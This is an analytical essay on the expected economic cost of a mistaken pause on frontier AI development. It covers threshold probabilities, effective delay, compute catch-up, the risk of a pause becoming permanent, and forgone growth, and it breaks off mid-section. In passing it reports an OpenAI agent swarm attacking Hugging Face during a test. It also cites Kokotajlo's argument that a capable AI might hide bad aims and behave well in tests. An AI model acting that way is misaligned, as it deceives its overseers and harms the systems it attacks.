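# Estimating the cost of a mistaken pause on frontier AI development

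## What a mistaken pause is and how its cost is counted

Frontier development is the training and improvement of the world's most capable artificial intelligence models. A handful of companies do this work, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Frontier development does not include using existing models, so a hospital that runs last year's model could keep running it if all frontier development stopped.

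A pause is a deliberate halt or sharp slowdown of frontier AI development, for a set time or with no end date. Its supporters want to prevent a catastrophe, most often humans losing control of AI systems more capable than themselves, or someone using such a system for large cyberattacks or a biological weapon. A pause that prevents a catastrophe is worth a great deal, but a pause is mistaken if the catastrophe would not have happened without it. Whatever a mistaken pause delays or destroys is a loss with no benefit to offset it.

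A pause can be mistaken in its outcome even if the decision to pause was a good one. A town that evacuates before a hurricane, and then watches the storm veer out to sea, may still have decided well. The town can see where the storm went, but after a pause on AI, the world may never learn whether researchers used the time to remove a real danger or whether there was none, because nothing goes wrong in either case. People therefore estimate the cost of a false alarm in advance, by supposing that the danger is absent and asking what the pause would then give up. That supposition is slightly too simple, since a pause that was mistaken about loss of control might still have prevented some ordinary cybercrime.

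### From two weeks to no end date

The word "pause" can mean very different things. In 2023 an open letter signed by Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, among others, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not sign.

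Three years later OpenAI halted some of its training. A swarm of its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, and early evidence suggested that OpenAI's coming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber danger on the company's own scale. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 19 August its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. The company acknowledged significant costs and delays to its frontier research, and estimated that the new monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored models use. This is the closest thing in 2026 to a pause with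 a measured cost, though it covered only part of one company's work.

A month later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing the whole industry. He believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if the companies spent the time on safety research. He also insists that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so whether his proposal amounts to a pause depends on how sharply the companies would slow. By November he rejected a pause more firmly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days in which a company may not use a markedly stronger new model to help build later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026),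 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, writes that the "inadequacy" of this offer left him nearly speechless.

The cost of a halt depends on the effective delay, which is how much later the benefits of AI arrive. This can differ a lot from the length of the halt. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the 14-day wait would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of very fast progress. He estimates that postponing one large training run by six weeks while research continued would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates this delay.

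Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, is a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In July 2026 it published a far longer slowdown, "AI 2040: Plan A", in which the United States and China agree to restrain frontier development together. Semafor describes it as a pause of "a couple of years". In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the announcement of the plan, superintelligence (AI far beyond any human mind) arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the agreement. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, describes the intervening years in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries raise a shared ceiling on capabilities from the early 2030s, then stop in the middle of the decade at AI about as able as the greatest human geniuses. They hold there until researchers have worked out how to make stronger systems safe.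 Cost estimates for this same plan could differ by a factor of five depending only on whether they count "a couple of years" or the ten-year postponement of superintelligence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go furthest, arguing in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nations should ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in a footnote to his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that their proposed treaty has no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait.

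### Two kinds of false alarm

Most of the fear behind these proposals concerns a takeoff, a period of explosive progress in which AI systems do AI research and each generation speeds up the next. The economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) borrows the AI Futures Project's definition, in which the takeoff runs from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to the first that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The project thinks this would last a year and a half at full speed.

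An alarm about a takeoff can be false in two ways. In the no-takeoff case, AI progress would have stayed gradual anyway, without the dangers or rewards of an explosion. A pause then means that the world goes without somewhat better models for as long as the effective delay lasts. People can keep using the existing models, and may still get much more out of them. The Semafor column on Plan A argues that if frontier development stopped at once, current capabilities would still feed years of innovation and growth, given enough data centres. This is a columnist's judgement with no calculation behind it, and it leaves out spending that depends on expectations of better models. NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* cites a Bloomberg Economics estimate that AI-related investment made up about half of recent US growth of roughly 2% a year. A pause could reduce that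 contribution even if no takeoff was coming.

In the safe-takeoff case, AI would have advanced explosively with good results, so a pause postpones an economic and medical transformation. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Bostrom goes further and models rejuvenation medicine that raises average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expects double- and even triple-digit yearly growth during Plan A's slowdown, so the unrestrained path he compares it with is faster still. Delaying any of this by a year would lose far more than delaying a better programming assistant by a year.

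So an estimate that assumes explosive growth or a cure for ageing applies only to the safe-takeoff case. It may be a good estimate of that case, but it is misleading when quoted as the cost of a false alarm in general, because it assumes that a takeoff is near, which many sceptics of AI risk deny. Alexander concedes that if the world is only on track for some modest innovations in the 2040s, then he is "wrong about everything" and the choice hardly matters. In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1, who admires Plan A, regrets that it includes so little about what happens if progress is slower than expected.

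The distinction also reveals a common inconsistency in the public argument. One objection to a pause is that talk of superintelligence is hype, and another is that a pause would forfeit the cure for cancer that superintelligence was about to deliver. Each is reasonable, but a person who relies fully on both is counting the benefits of a takeoff they say won't happen.

### The threshold rule

Why put a number on the cost at all? Because the size of the cost settles how likely a disaster must be before a pause is worth making. Let *p* be the probability of disaster if development goes on, *L* the loss that a pause would avoid, and *C* the cost of pausing. Carrying on means an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Pausing means paying *C*. A decision-maker who wants the smaller expected loss pauses when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or, dividing by *L*, when

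*p* > *C* / *L*.

In an invented example with costs measured in years of world income, the cost of the disaster is fixed at 50 years while the cost of the pause varies.

| Cost of the pause (years of world income) | Threshold probability | Decision at a 10% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | pause |
| 1 | 2% | pause |
| 10 | 20% | carry on |

Each tenfold rise in the cost raises the threshold tenfold. Some insiders put the risk at the 10% in the last column or higher. An Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade above 10%, The Indian Express reported. For somebody who puts the risk at exactly 10%, whether to pause depends on how much a false alarm would cost. A pause is worthwhile in every row at 75%, the probability that the AI Futures Project uses in a worked example of a full-speed takeoff.

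In this form, the rule counts the same cost for a pause whether or not the disaster was coming. An alternative is to count the cost only when the alarm is false and to define *L* as the loss minus the cost of the delay. The condition then becomes *p* / (1 − *p*) > *C* / *L*, which lowers the 20% threshold to about 17% and barely changes the other two.

Nobody knows beforehand which kind of false alarm a mistaken pause would be, so *C* has to be an average. Suppose one false alarm in ten would be a safe-takeoff case costing 10 years of world income, and the other nine would be no-takeoff cases costing a tenth of a year. The average cost is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.09 years, which gives a threshold of about 2.2%. More than nine-tenths of that cost comes from the safe-takeoff case, although it is much rarer. Counting only the safe-takeoff case would give a threshold of 20%, about nine times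 too high, while counting only the no-takeoff case would give 0.2%, about eleven times too low. The result therefore depends heavily on the probability of a safe takeoff, which is a question about AI that more careful economics can't answer.

A pause may also fail to remove the danger. If it lowers the probability of disaster from *p₀* to *p₁*, the condition becomes (*p₀* − *p₁*) × *L* > *C*. Gan's paper gives numbers for both sides of this inequality. In his scenario, a laboratory spends a period entirely on safety research, then resumes development along its old path and puts its spare computing power into more safety work. At the lowest productivity of safety research for which this policy still delivers what was promised, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, against 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years. Gan reports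 risk and service value separately, but together they imply that the policy is worthwhile if a catastrophe costs more than 0.13 / 0.67, or about a fifth, of the value of five years' services, which an irreversible loss of human control surely does. However, the 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgement. If the true danger were 1%, and the research removed all of it, the catastrophe would have to cost more than 13 times the five-year value of the services. Many people would still say that it does, but the margin is much thinner, and Gan's cost covers only the laboratory's customers, not the rest of the economy.

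### Putting a delay in units

Everything in the rule depends on stating *C* and *L* in the same unit, and four ideas do most of the work.

The first distinction is between delayed and permanent losses. Gan's policy gives up all the service value of its first two years but only 13% over five, because the services arrive late and then continue. Other losses are permanent. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that medicine learned to cure a few years later. The cost of a pause therefore includes both postponed income, much of which the world eventually gets, and the lives that end during the wait.

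Economists value a benefit that is delayed but not lost by using a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they count later benefits for less than present ones. At 3%, a common middle value and the one in Bostrom's main tables, a single benefit worth 100 today is worth about 94 if it comes two years late and about 74 if it comes ten years late. At a rate of zero, it keeps its full value however long the wait. If the benefit would come every year, a delay also loses the benefits of the years spent waiting, which later years don't replace.

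Deaths require a different conversion, the value of a statistical life, which is the money that people or governments give up per death avoided when they reduce small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to avoid, on average, one death. The figure lets an analyst add deaths to lost income, but it comes from choices about tiny risks to individuals, so applying it to a risk that everybody dies at once is a large extrapolation. If an analyst uses it for *L* as well as *C*, both estimates depend on it.

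Finally, the estimate depends on whose welfare counts. On the person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist now, or will exist whatever we choose, matter. Deaths of living people during a delay weigh heavily, and the loss from human extinction is the rest of the lives of those now alive. The impersonal view also counts everyone who might ever live, including people who will exist only if we act one way. The loss from extinction then includes all future generations, so *L* becomes enormous and the threshold falls close to zero for any pause that actually lowers the risk of extinction. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view in his 2026 paper, but notes there that in 2003 he found even very long delays could be worthwhile on the impersonal view.

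## How long the benefits would really be delayed

If governments halt frontier development for one year, the benefits of AI may be delayed by much less than a year. People will keep using existing models, which many firms have barely begun to adopt. If chipmakers and data-centre builders keep working through the pause, researchers will also have far more computing power when they resume. But a pause planned for a year may last for decades, and even a small chance of that can outweigh everything that shortens the delay.

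### Using the models that already exist

How much users lose from a pause depends on what limits their use of AI. Suppose the best models could do ten useful jobs for a typical firm, which has learned to use them for four and learns one more each year. This firm would lose nothing from a one-year freeze, because it would need six years to learn everything the existing models can do. A second firm always uses models that were new five years ago, because buying, testing and retraining take that long. A one-year pause would reach this firm five years later and still delay its benefits by a full year, although at a 3% discount rate the loss would count for about 14% less because it comes later.

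Slow adoption therefore shortens the delay only if firms' ability to use AI is the bottleneck. In a late-2026 column for Mint, a University of Chicago finance professor who once ran India's central bank suggests that for most firms it is. AI may have solved a variant of a famous problem about fluid flow, he writes, but his own bank still has no chatbot that can reliably sort out a funds transfer. A few early adopters have bots that negotiate contracts or match invoices to deliveries, but mainstream businesses are moving slowly and can use only modest capabilities. He adds that Anthropic has launched a joint venture, Ode, which places its engineers inside companies outside the technology industry. This is an informed impression without survey figures, and it leaves open whether better models would speed up adoption. A more reliable chatbot might need less engineering around it, in which case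 a pause would delay benefits for the bank as well as for research.

Kokotajlo, who wants a slowdown, claims that freezing AI at today's capabilities would still produce an "internet-scale transformation over 20 years" (Rodriguez and Cox 2026, summarising his July interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast). Like the Semafor columnist's similar judgement, this claim comes without a calculation. It also looks much less reassuring given his other expectations. In Plan A, the economy grows so fast in the 2030s that governments have to cap growth at one doubling a year. If the world would otherwise have grown that fast, an internet-scale transformation over 20 years would replace only a small part of what was lost. Existing models could cover much of the loss in the no-takeoff case, but very little in the safe-takeoff case.

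Some opponents of a pause go further and argue that stopping AI would eventually mean stopping most innovation. Supporters often say they favour technology in general and make an exception for AI because of its unusual dangers. Opponents reply that this exception would grow to cover nearly everything. Simple growth models predict that AI able to substitute for human labour would raise economic growth at least tenfold. AI would then drive most new technology and most improvements in living standards, so halting it would remove the source of nearly all growth. On this view, pausing AI today is like pausing electricity in 1880, when it was one technology among many but most later ones would depend on it.

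The argument is strongest if the AI that could replace human labour is still to come, and weaker against a pause that leaves existing AI running. In the electricity comparison, a freeze on the technology in 1880 would have left almost nothing to spread, because Thomas Edison had not yet opened his first central power station. A freeze in 1930 would still have left engineers with decades of work wiring up farms and factories. Disagreements about the cost of an AI pause are often about whether AI in 2026 is more like electricity in 1880 or in 1930.

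If the argument is right, a year's pause also costs more as AI's share of growth rises. Bostrom thinks a pause would do the most for safety at a late stage, when researchers can study and test the dangerous system itself or something close to it. A mistaken pause may therefore cost the most at the stage when pausing would be most useful for safety.

The length of the delay also depends on how the pause is enforced. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, starts with a simple version in which companies must use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers. Under this rule, the chips that used to train new models would serve hospitals, banks and programmers. A pause enforced by limiting the supply of chips would instead make existing models scarcer and more expensive to run. It would also slow robotics, since developers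 train robots partly in computer simulations. The Mint columnist notes that many American politicians want to pause approvals for new data centres, and he welcomes this because costlier AI would give firms and regulators time to adapt. But the years of growth that the Semafor columnist expects from current models depend on building more data centres, so a halt to construction could delay the benefits far more than a halt to training.

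### Computing power that grows during the wait

Gan's model of an AI laboratory, which covers only the takeoff, lets us calculate how much of a delay growing computing power can recover. At full speed, the laboratory uses 45% of its computing power, or compute, to serve customers, 50% for capability research (making models stronger) and 5% for safety research, and the takeoff lasts 18 months.

The results depend on two assumptions. The laboratory's compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. The pace of capability research rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it, so quadrupling compute doubles the pace. Stronger models also speed up research. By the end of the takeoff, they make it ten times as fast as at the start for the same compute.

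Gan's numbers are illustrative, not measured. He takes the 18 months and several other inputs from the AI Futures Project, whose staff offered them "for the sake of example" and described themselves as highly uncertain. He chose the six-month doubling time and the division of compute himself.

Suppose the laboratory does no capability research for the first year. It then has four times as much compute as when it stopped, so one eighth of the new total equals half of the old total. With 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, it can retrace the path it would have followed, at the same speed, with every advance arriving exactly 12 months late. In general, a laboratory that starts *τ* months late needs a share of

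50% × 2^(−*τ*/6).

Gan calls this a replay. It doesn't shorten the delay, but it frees three-quarters of the compute that capability research would have used.

To catch up, the laboratory has to put the full 50% back into capability research. Its research capacity, the square root of compute, doubles every 12 months, so the research done by month *t* is proportional to 2^(*t*/12) − 1. The full-speed laboratory finishes after 18 months, having done about 1.83 units (2^(18/12) − 1). A laboratory that does no capability research in the first year has done 2^(*t*/12) − 2 units by month *t*, so it reaches 1.83 at about month 23. The same calculation works for any earlier point in the research.

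| Point in the takeoff | Full speed (month) | After a 12-month pause (month) | Effective delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First advance beyond the starting model | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Halfway up Gan's capability scale | 15.1 | 21.1 | 6.0 |
| End of the takeoff | 18 | 23.2 | 5.2 |

A 12-month halt delays the end of the takeoff by only about five months, but it delays the first improvement after the pause by the full year. A cure that needs the most capable AI therefore arrives about five months late, plus any delay added by laboratory work and clinical trials, while a slightly better programming assistant arrives a year late.

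Catching up after the pause depends on compute growing while nobody trains new models. If compute doubled every year instead of every six months, and the full-speed takeoff still lasted 18 months, the final delay would be about 7.6 months. If compute stopped growing during the pause, the delay would be the full 12 months. Gan lists the assumption of steady compute growth among the model's limitations, and he holds compute constant for 12 months when he fits the model to the AI Futures Project's figures. Investors would decide whether growth continued, and their willingness to keep building depends partly on how much of AI's value they think requires new training runs.

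Some research could also continue during a pause. The AI Futures Project says that companies could stockpile training data and that human engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run models. It counts both as pitfalls of its proposal, but if the pause proved unnecessary, they would shorten the delay in benefits.

The same is true of catching up in general, which people who fear a takeoff regard as one of the main hazards of a pause. Kokotajlo expects that if an agreement between the United States and China collapsed, they would race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they would otherwise have. Plan A therefore calls for destroying the data centres built since the agreement if it breaks down. Bostrom also lists this overhang of unused compute and better algorithms among the ways a pause could backfire. Gan finds that a pause at the start of the takeoff slightly lowers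 the risk even when safety research achieves nothing, because the laboratory spends less time at each dangerous level once it resumes. But his calculation assumes that the danger of each step forward rises only in proportion to speed, and he accepts that a steeper rise could reverse the result.

If the alarm was false, a sudden rebound in research would not be dangerous, and the fastest possible recovery would be best. But the officials in charge would not know the alarm was false, so they would have the same reasons to hold the resumed research to a moderate pace as if the danger were real. The better they prevented a rebound, the closer the effective delay would come to the full length of the pause.

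### What customers give up

Users notice more than the delay in reaching a milestone, because the division of compute also changes while they wait. Gan measures the monthly value of AI services as the square root of model quality multiplied by the compute that serves customers. Quality rises tenfold over the takeoff.

By this measure, customers can benefit at the start of a pause. If the laboratory gives them all its compute, their share rises from 45% to 100%, which multiplies the value of their services by the square root of 1/0.45, or about 1.5. They miss out on better models, but capability rises slowly at first in Gan's scenario, and after a year they are still about 6% better off than at full speed. If the laboratory then returns to its old division of compute and catches up as in the table, Gan's equations imply that customers receive about 28% more value than at full speed in the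 first year, about a quarter less over two years and about 2% less over five. Gan doesn't report this calculation, which assumes that chips used for research can switch to serving customers immediately.

Customers lose more under the policies for which he does estimate a loss, because those policies use the freed compute for safety research. The policy with the 13% five-year loss begins with a year of safety research, and its customers get nothing until the replay ends in month 30. The loss is only 13% because compute and quality are growing so fast. At full speed, five years of services are worth 13.65 times as much as the first two years, so losing those two years removes only about 7% of the total. Most of the remaining loss comes from the six months that follow.

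The policy that loses the least value loses 4.1%. Under it, the laboratory learns for 7.5 months, then gives 21% of its compute to capability research, 40.1% to safety research and 38.9% to customers until the takeoff ends. Its customers still lose about half the value they would have had over the first two years, so the loss would look much larger to a politician facing an election within two years than to an economist looking at five.

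Gan's cheapest policy works only if safety research is as productive as he estimated, with a month of research at the usual 5% share removing 8.3% of all later danger. The 13% policy keeps the danger below his chosen monthly ceiling even if research is only 0.69 times as productive. The cost to customers therefore more than triples when regulators can't be sure how well safety research works. Customers bear the same extra cost in a false alarm, when there was no danger for the research to remove.

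Gan's model assumes that capability stops rising at the end of the takeoff, which makes all these percentages more favorable. Under that assumption, customers who start late eventually catch up with everyone else. If AI kept improving, a laboratory following the replay would remain 7.5 or 12 months behind, and the loss would continue past the point where the model ends it.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that slower research delays both better models and the release of compute used for capability research. The 4.1% figure leaves out the second delay, because in that calculation customers go back to a 45% share of compute once the takeoff ends. If they could have all the compute that capability research no longer needed, the figure would rise to about 4.6%. Whether they could is uncertain. Gan cites a filing in which Anthropic describes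 its compute as "a single, fungible pool" but also warns that it might hold infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

He also cites one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, which show at least 73% of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. His model assumes 55%. If the accounts are a good guide to how such laboratories divide their chips, a pause that moved all of them to serving customers would nearly double the initial value of the laboratories' services. The early gain would be larger than in Gan's scenario, provided that customers could use that much more of the same AI.

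### When a pause outlasts its reason

So far we have assumed that the pause ends on schedule. Bostrom worries that governments could keep extending a brief moratorium without ever deciding to make it permanent, so that it "calcifies into a de facto permaban".

Bostrom describes two ways a pause could be extended again and again even if everybody intends to resume. First, people often care much more about immediate drawbacks than distant ones, so they may postpone the launch each time the date arrives. Second, if the people who control the launch are never very old or very sick, each of them would personally do better by waiting a few decades, and by then a new group with its own reasons to wait will have taken over. Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless postponement. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad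 discretion over timing.

The risk of permanence therefore depends on who imposes the pause. A company that uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions can wait only until one of them catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, and Bostrom thinks it is more likely to last too long if it grows out of a mass movement that stigmatises advanced AI than if officials adopt it for technical reasons. He thinks a strict international ban carries the greatest risk, because development could not continue anywhere else. The arrangement that best prevents rivals from continuing is therefore also the most likely to become permanent, which is a problem for supporters of a pause.

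The length of the delay depends largely on what has to happen before work resumes. The AI Futures Project describes its simplest pause as a stopgap until the government has measures in place that allow training to restart, so slow officials could extend it without anyone deciding to. Plan A permits the pause to continue indefinitely if researchers can't make stronger AI safe.

A false alarm makes that condition especially hard to meet. Kokotajlo argues that a capable AI with bad aims might realise that it has them and hide them until it no longer needs to. If he is right, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety, since a harmless system and a deceptive one could produce the same results. Regulators who insisted on proof might never allow development to resume, even though there had never been any danger. The AI Futures Project proposes a more flexible rule for the United States,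 which would let companies advance when they could make a strong case for safety and would loosen the limits if China sped up. This would make a permanent halt less likely, but outside assessors would still have to judge the risk.

Past moratoria have ended in very different ways. In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Their letter also called for an international meeting early the next year. At that meeting, held at Asilomar in California in February 1975, scientists replaced the moratorium with safety rules for most of the work, about seven months after the letter. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, issued formal guidelines in 1976.

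The American government's pause on "gain-of-function" research lasted more than five times as long. In October 2014 it stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. It lifted the pause 38 months later, in December 2017, once it had a new system for reviewing such work. Officials had to agree on a policy before funding could resume, whereas Berg's group was working towards a meeting with a set date.

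Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, stalled for two decades without any moratorium that somebody could lift. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. The rice's inventors published the first version in 2000. The Philippines became the first country to approve commercial growing in 2021, and a court there revoked the permits in 2024. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that the delay had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India alone over the previous decade. They assumed the rice was ready to plant from the early 2000s, but early versions contained little of the vitamin's precursor and breeders struggled to match the yields of ordinary rice. Regulation and political opposition caused some of the delay, but probably not all of it.

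None of these halts lasted 30 years, but others have. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling from 1986, with a review due by 1990, and the ban is still in force. Whaling nations and conservationists disagree about whether that is a success, but the ban shows that setting a review date doesn't guarantee a halt will end. We can't estimate a probability for AI from a handful of well-known cases, but they suggest that a planned end helps and that a long extension is a serious possibility.

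### How a small chance of a very long pause adds up

The effect on the expected delay is simple to calculate. Suppose a one-year pause has a 5% chance of lasting 30 years and otherwise ends on time. The expected delay is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 30 = 2.45 years,

or about two and a half times the announced length. The 5% is only an illustration, and the answer changes quickly with it.

| Chance that the pause lasts 30 years | Expected delay (years) |
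|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 1% | 1.3 |
| 5% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 3.9 |

At a 5% probability, the long pause accounts for 1.5 years of the 2.45-year expected delay, and it accounts for more than half whenever its probability exceeds about 3%. Discounting reduces its weight. For a yearly benefit discounted at 3%, a one-year delay loses about 3% of the total value and a 30-year delay loses about 59%. The average loss then equals that from a guaranteed two-year delay.

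Catching up after a pause would shorten the expected delay less than reducing the chance of a very long pause. If Gan's scenario is right and a pause that ends on time delays the most advanced AI by only five months, the expected delay falls from 2.45 years to about 1.9, because the 5% chance of a 30-year pause still adds 1.5 years. An expiry date that cut that chance to 1% would reduce the expected delay to 1.3 years, even without any catching up. But it would also end a pause that had turned out to be necessary.

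## Economic growth forgone

To turn a delay into lost income, we need one more number: how much AI would have added to economic growth each year. Call this added growth *g* and the effective delay *d*. A pause makes the economy miss *d* years of the extra growth. Afterwards it grows as fast as it would have done anyway, but from a lower starting point, so its yearly output is lower by roughly

*g* × *d*

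for as long as the lag lasts. If AI adds half a percentage point a year and a pause delays it by two years, output ends up about 1% lower.

In the formula, *g* should include only the growth that depends on frontier development, since firms could keep learning to use existing models during a pause. Forecasts rarely separate this growth from the growth that existing models would bring, so using a whole forecast for *g* tends to overstate the loss.

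### One year's delay in dollars

World output was about $111 trillion a year in the mid-2020s. The output lost to a one-year delay depends almost entirely on whose forecast we use. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), by the MIT economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, is among the most cautious. It estimates that AI will add a total of between 0.93% and 1.56% to American GDP over ten years, or roughly a tenth of a percentage point a year. Some growth economists take seriously the possibility of "explosive" growth of 30% a year or more. The table also includes growth of 10%, about five times the usual American rate of 2%.

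| Assumed effect of AI | Added growth per year (points) | Output lost in the first year | Loss over ten years, discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's lowest estimate | 0.093 | $103 billion | $1.0 trillion |
| Acemoglu's highest estimate | 0.156 | $173 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| 10% growth instead of 2% | 8 | $8.9 trillion | $118 trillion |
| 30% growth instead of 2% | 28 | $31 trillion | $1,070 trillion |

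The first-year loss in the bottom row is about 300 times the one in the top row, for the same pause.

These estimates are highly simplified. They apply American forecasts to the whole world, although poorer countries may adopt AI more slowly, and they assume that the faster growth would have started immediately and at full strength. They count output at market prices, so they leave out longer lives and anything else that people value but don't buy. The starting figure is also uncertain, but this matters much less because a world output of $104 trillion would lower every number by only about 6%.

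The formula itself is an approximation that works for small losses. The exact shortfall, as a share of what output would have been, is

1 − ((1 + *b*) / (1 + *b* + *g*))^*d*,

where *b* is growth without AI. For a one-year delay to 10% growth, this gives 7.3%, close to the 8% from simple multiplication. For a pause that drags on for 30 years, multiplication gives an impossible 240%, while the exact formula gives 90%. Under Acemoglu's forecast, by contrast, the yearly loss could never exceed about 1.5% of output even if the pause lasted for ever, because that is all AI would have added. A very long pause is therefore far more dangerous to an economy on the edge of explosive growth than to one where AI is a modest improvement.

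### How the yearly losses add up

The lag ends only if AI's contribution to output levels off. Suppose AI adds 1.56% to output over ten years and nothing after that, and a pause delays these gains by a year. Output is then 0.156% lower than it would have been in each of the first ten years, and catches up in the eleventh, when the last of the gains arrive. The ten shortfalls add up to 1.56% of one year's output, or $1.7 trillion.

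If a technology's yearly benefit eventually stops growing, the total undiscounted loss from a delay equals the final yearly benefit multiplied by the length of the delay, however slowly the benefit arrives. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. If the gain then stayed at 3.7% and the same percentages applied worldwide, a one-year delay would cost about $4 trillion at today's level of output, spread over half a century.

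Discounting changes these totals slightly. A 3% discount rate shrinks later losses, but 2% annual economic growth makes the same percentage loss larger in dollars each year, so the ten-year total for Acemoglu's highest estimate falls only from $1.7 trillion to $1.6 trillion.

If AI raises growth permanently, the delayed economy never catches up. At 10% growth, the yearly loss rises from $8.9 trillion in the first year to about $21 trillion in the tenth. Because growth is faster than the discount rate, each year adds more to the discounted total than the year before. That total is $118 trillion over ten years and about $346 trillion over twenty, and it grows without limit, so any figure quoted for this case depends on how many years the analyst counts.

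Nobody expects an economy to grow by 10% a year for ever, so the calculation needs an assumption about when fast growth ends. The other way to keep the total finite is to recognise that an extra dollar matters less to people who are already rich, which the next section discusses.

### Is a year of slightly faster growth worth a trillion dollars?

A popular argument against a pause starts from much smaller changes in growth. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, Matt Clancy, an economist at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, supposes that technological progress speeds up by a twentieth for one year and then returns to normal. American income per person would grow by 2.1% that year instead of 2%, which he estimates would be worth about $1.2 trillion.

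Clancy's rough calculation starts with GDP per person of about $90,000. An extra 0.1% is $90 a year, or $30.6 billion across 340 million Americans. The average American is about 40 and will work for another 25 years, which brings the total to $765 billion. Clancy then adds the value of better health. American life expectancy has typically risen by about 0.1 years each year, and a 5% larger rise would add 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. At $282,000 for a year of life, the lowest value that the American health department uses, this is worth $1,410 a person, or $479 billion in all. The income and health gains add up to $1.24 trillion.

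The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If we let the $30.6 billion grow with the economy and discount it at 3%, the income part falls to about $660 billion over 25 years. If the gain lasts forever, as Clancy's reasoning implies, the income part rises to about $3.1 trillion, though a 5% discount rate would bring it back to $1 trillion. The health part would be more than five times as large at the department's highest value for a year of life, $1.5 million. Clancy's fuller model, which includes people not yet born and discounts future benefits, also gives $1.2 trillion at its default settings. *What is progress worth?*, Clancy's explainer for the model, puts the value in the low trillions. A trillion dollars is therefore still a reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate for the United States.

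In a comment in Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier* (2026), the AI policy researcher Krier cites Clancy's result and says that talk of pausing AI makes him think of the enormous value that would be lost over time. He concludes that the bar for delaying technology should be high. Clancy compares faster progress to a runner who sprints briefly and stays ahead afterwards. Using the result to estimate the cost of a pause requires the reverse assumption, that a pause would slow American growth by about 0.1 points for a year and the country would never make up the lost ground.

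Acemoglu's forecast almost exactly meets the first condition, since his estimates imply 0.09 to 0.16 percentage points a year. It doesn't meet the second, because the benefits stop growing after ten years and the delayed economy catches up. The resulting loss of American income is $285 billion to $477 billion before discounting, well below Clancy's $765 billion. If the technology keeps improving, Clancy's figure is the better guide. The health part of that figure applies to a pause only to the extent that frontier AI would have sped up medicine.

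Even if the full $1.24 trillion were lost, about 4% of one year's American output, it would only slightly raise the chance of disaster needed to justify a pause. Under the threshold rule, if a disaster would cost 50 years of output and a pause would prevent it, the pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster exceeds about 0.08%. Krier's conclusion holds only if the loss of growth is much larger or a pause does little to reduce the danger.

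### Counting the tasks AI can do

Acemoglu's forecast is so low because he relies on Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, when a technology makes part of the economy cheaper to run, the productivity gain for the whole economy is approximately that part's share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving there.

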